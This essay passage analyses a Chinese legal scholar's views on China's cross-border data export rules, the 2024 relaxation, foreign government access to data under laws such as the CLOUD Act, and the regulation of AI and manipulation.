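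The drafters defined an export broadly. Data stored on a Chinese server could count as leaving China if someone abroad could view it, although public web pages were exempt. Transfers within a corporate group counted too. Hong's 2022 slides still use this definition and label the guidelines a draft, so five years later the guidelines were being used as a reference but had not become a finished standard.

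Hong's view at the time was fairly liberal. He wrote that "data flows are the norm, and circumstances where flows are limited are the exception", and thought the CAC's draft regulation reflected this well. He also called data a "national basic strategic resource". New America takes this to mean that the government wanted to know what kinds of data were crossing the border.

The CAC's first draft, from April 2017, seems inconsistent with Hong's description. It would have required all personal information and important data to stay in mainland China, while the Cybersecurity Law imposed that duty only on operators of critical infrastructure. Chinese and foreign companies objected, and the CAC dropped the requirement in a second draft in May. A third version, in August, removed a rule that would have triggered an assessment at 1,000 gigabytes. It is unclear which version Hong was praising.

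The changes did not satisfy the United States. In September 2017 it told the World Trade Organization that the burden would fall disproportionately on foreign companies, which routinely send data to their headquarters.

### The three routes out

The CAC issued its final assessment rules in July 2022, after several more drafts. By then the Personal Information Protection Law had set out three main routes for sending personal information abroad. A company can pass a security assessment by the CAC, obtain certification from a specialised body, or sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient. It must also inform the people concerned and obtain their separate consent.

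Companies could not always choose the easiest route. Under the CAC's 2022 measures, a company needed a security assessment if:

- it wanted to send important data;
- it operated critical infrastructure, or handled the personal information of more than a million people, and wanted to send any personal information;
- since 1 January of the previous year it had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people, or sensitive information on 10,000.

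The million-person test counted everyone whose information the company handled, including people whose data never left China. A large retailer could therefore need the CAC's approval to send a few staff records to a foreign parent.

Important data was a harder problem because its scope was unclear. Hong acknowledged this in 2022 and referred companies to draft guides. His examples include production capacity and stocks of strategic materials, and data that directly supports the core business of a critical industry. The category excludes personal information and state secrets, but it may include statistics drawn from very large amounts of personal information.

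In serious cases, a company could be fined up to 10 million yuan for illegally exporting important data, and up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for illegally exporting personal information. A cautious company that was unsure whether it needed an assessment therefore had good reason to apply for one anyway, or to keep the data in China.

### Who examines foreign law

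A company had to assess the risks itself before it applied to the CAC. Hong compares the two reviews line by line and finds them very similar:

| Question | Company's own assessment | CAC's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the transfer lawful, legitimate and necessary? | Yes | Yes |
| How much data is involved, and how sensitive is it? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the data leak or be misused? | Yes | Yes |
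| Does the contract set out adequate security duties? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the recipient keep its promises? | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Do the recipient country's laws and security conditions put the data at risk? | Not listed | Yes |
| Has the company complied with Chinese law? | Not listed | Yes |

Hong points out that only the CAC's list includes the recipient country's laws. This makes some sense, since a regulator can study a foreign legal system once, while each exporter would have to start again. In practice, companies still cannot ignore the question, and in slides from 2022 Hong advises them to consider the political and legal environment abroad when judging whether a recipient can protect the data. Sha (2024), in *An Analysis of the "Adequate Protection Principle" in the Cross-Border Data Flow*, finds that adequate protection abroad is one of the matters to assess when a company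 files a standard contract, as well as in security assessments. The EU, by contrast, publishes a list of countries whose protection it considers adequate.

The self-assessment resembles the management-based regulation that Hong favoured in 2016, because the company has to analyse its own risks. But the CAC then reviews most of the same issues and can refuse permission. This deals with the weakness in his 2016 proposal, which did not say who would judge the quality of companies' plans, although much of the work is done twice.

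Approval lasted two years. A company had to apply again sooner if, for example, the purpose of the transfer changed, the recipient came under new control, or a change in foreign law affected the data's security. Hong also warned that companies that signed a contract with the recipient before the assessment could be in breach if they then failed it. He recommended making approval a condition of the contract, or making failure a ground for ending it.

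### Costs and the 2024 relaxation

Hong's list of risks explains why a government might want to review transfers, but it does not show that so many of them needed review. The Chinese scholars Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang, of Renmin University, argue that the rules do not form a coherent system, fit poorly with international rules, and impose considerable costs without achieving the expected results.

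In September 2023 the CAC itself changed course and proposed exempting most companies that send limited data abroad for everyday business (Sacks, Luo and Webster, *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking*, 2024). The existing rules put companies through a slow and risky process even for ordinary tasks such as handling staff records. In Sacks, Luo and Webster's view, regulators seem to have found that scrutinising transfers indiscriminately was hurting growth and foreign investment.

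The final provisions took effect on 22 March 2024. They kept the three routes (VTeam, *China Eases Regulation of Outbound Data Flow*, 2024), but fewer transfers now had to use them. Han Kun's lawyers expected a much lighter burden for companies that had a strong need to send data abroad or did so only for internal management. The CAC also changed the numerical thresholds and the counting period. Free trade zones could draw up "negative lists" of restricted data, and eligible companies could more easily export data not on them. The CAC remained cautious about important data and sensitive personal information.

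After the change, applications for security assessments fell by about 60 percent and filings of standard contracts by about half, according to figures from Wang Qi, a CAC official, cited in Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*. Companies waited fewer than 30 working days on average for a result, compared with the 45 that the rules allow.

By December 2024 the CAC had completed 285 assessments and rejected 27. Most of the rejected companies had not obtained proper consent from individuals. Only a few failed because the export of important data was unnecessary or posed a security risk. The high pass rate suggests that much of the burden fell on transfers the CAC had no reason to stop. But some companies may have improved or abandoned their plans before applying, and the figures do not show how many.

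The 2024 rules are closer to Hong's description of the free flow of data as the norm than the 2022 rules were. His opinion of the relaxation is unknown.

*Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut, 2026) examines how China's rules on sensitive health, genomic and biometric data are shaping AI development, biotechnology and international research.

### When foreign police want the data

Foreign governments also demand data from companies. In January 2021 Hong published an article in *Global Law Review* on how the United States, the EU and China obtain evidence stored abroad and how they handle such demands from other governments. Hong calls the two sides of the problem "taking" and "blocking".

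Traditionally, one government asks another for legal assistance. This respects sovereignty but is slow. Hong cites research showing that requests to the United States took ten months on average. Police have therefore pressured companies directly. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook executive after WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, refused to provide messages in a drug case.

Much of the article discusses a dispute between Microsoft and the US government over a suspect's emails, which Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the country where the data was located had jurisdiction. The government argued that it could reach any data controlled by a company subject to American law. Hong sees drawbacks in both rules. Under Microsoft's rule, criminals can pick services that keep their data in uncooperative countries. Companies may have to break one country's law to obey another's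 under the US government's rule, and countries may respond by requiring data to stay within their borders.

Congress settled the matter in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which adopted the control test. The act also lets approved foreign governments request data directly from American companies if those governments meet conditions on privacy and human rights and offer the United States similar access. In Hong's phrase, the law turns American companies into an extension of American territory.

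The EU has fewer global internet companies, so it relies on the size of its market. A Belgian court ordered Yahoo, which had no office in Belgium, to disclose user data because it actively served Belgian customers. The EU later proposed a similar rule for criminal evidence across its member states. When foreign authorities want data from Europe, however, the EU still prefers formal legal assistance.

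China emphasised territory both when other countries sought data in China and when it sought data abroad. Under a 2018 law, no person or organisation in China may give evidence to a foreign country without official consent. Hong acknowledges an inconsistency in China's position. China had refused to join the Convention on Cybercrime, partly because the treaty lets investigators retrieve some data directly from other countries. Yet rules that China's top court, top prosecutor and police ministry issued in 2016 let Chinese police do much the same. In Hong's reading, a later police regulation ended the practice.

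He also argues that blocking alone would serve China badly. The United States and the EU both had something to trade, so they were more likely to agree with each other and leave China out of the rule-making. Chinese companies would have to keep splitting their products into domestic and foreign versions, as ByteDance does with Douyin and TikTok, and would lose the advantages of running one global service. China could try to stop foreign companies from controlling any data within its borders, but this would conflict with its policy of opening its markets.

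Hong would instead keep the approval requirement, with clear procedures and deadlines, while negotiating faster cooperation with other countries. He suggests starting with bilateral agreements or with members of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. He also wants to broaden the idea of data sovereignty to include Chinese companies' ability to gather and use data worldwide. He notes that American power over data depends on American companies operating around the world.

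Hong makes this strategic argument from the point of view of the Chinese state and its companies. The people whose messages the police want to read appear in it mainly as customers who might leave a service they no longer trust. Hong also says little about why other countries would accept a wider global role for Chinese companies if they feared that Beijing could obtain the data.

Xu Ke, writing in the same issue, instead treats the free flow of data as the basic rule and security as a limit on it. He proposes a formal channel through which other countries could obtain data from China on reciprocal terms. Hong also wants cooperation but puts more weight on flexible handling by the Chinese authorities.

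### From privacy to manipulation

In his 2023 slides, Hong begins his account of AI with the personal data that devices collect, and describes three stages. In the first, a phone sends information to a server, which stores it and does simple calculations. The main concerns are the permissions an app requests, how it obtains consent, and who the company shares the data with. Familiar principles, such as stating a purpose and collecting only the data needed for it, cover most of these concerns.

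Sensors then spread beyond the phone, and companies can combine the data they collect from different places. Consent becomes harder to manage because people may not notice a sensor or foresee what the combined data will reveal.

With AI, devices also make decisions, some of them without waiting for a central server, and the system begins to act on the person. A camera that recognises a shopper raises a privacy question. If the shop's system uses that information to set a price, it may treat the shopper unfairly. If it identifies when the shopper is least able to resist an offer, it can manipulate them.

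Hong therefore argues that the law should protect users' expectations of privacy, ensure fair treatment, and prevent manipulation. He matches these three tasks to the three stages, although in his own account fairness and manipulation both become problems only at the AI stage. The scheme is useful because it shows the limits of consent. Someone can agree to share data and still suffer from an unfair decision based on it. But Hong does not say how to define fairness or how a regulator would distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which are the main difficulties.

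He approaches generative AI from another direction, as a matter of online content. He places it in a line of regulation that runs from the 2011 rules on internet services to later ones on recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered media. He lists three problems:

- **Harmful content:** whether to act before or after it appears.
- **Black-box technology:** how to test a system whose workings are hidden.
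- **Training data:** how good the data is.

These are headings for a talk, and Hong does not work out answers. His three stages deal with what a system does to its user, but these headings also reflect a concern with what the public sees. One of the content rules he lists applies specifically to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society.

The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI supports research and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Hung Chin-fu, a political scientist in Taiwan, objects that it contains no individual rights to privacy, information or redress. The Personal Information Protection Law narrows this gap with its rules on automated decisions. It is unknown how Hong's views on AI have developed since 2023, or whether he has taken a position on severe risks from it.
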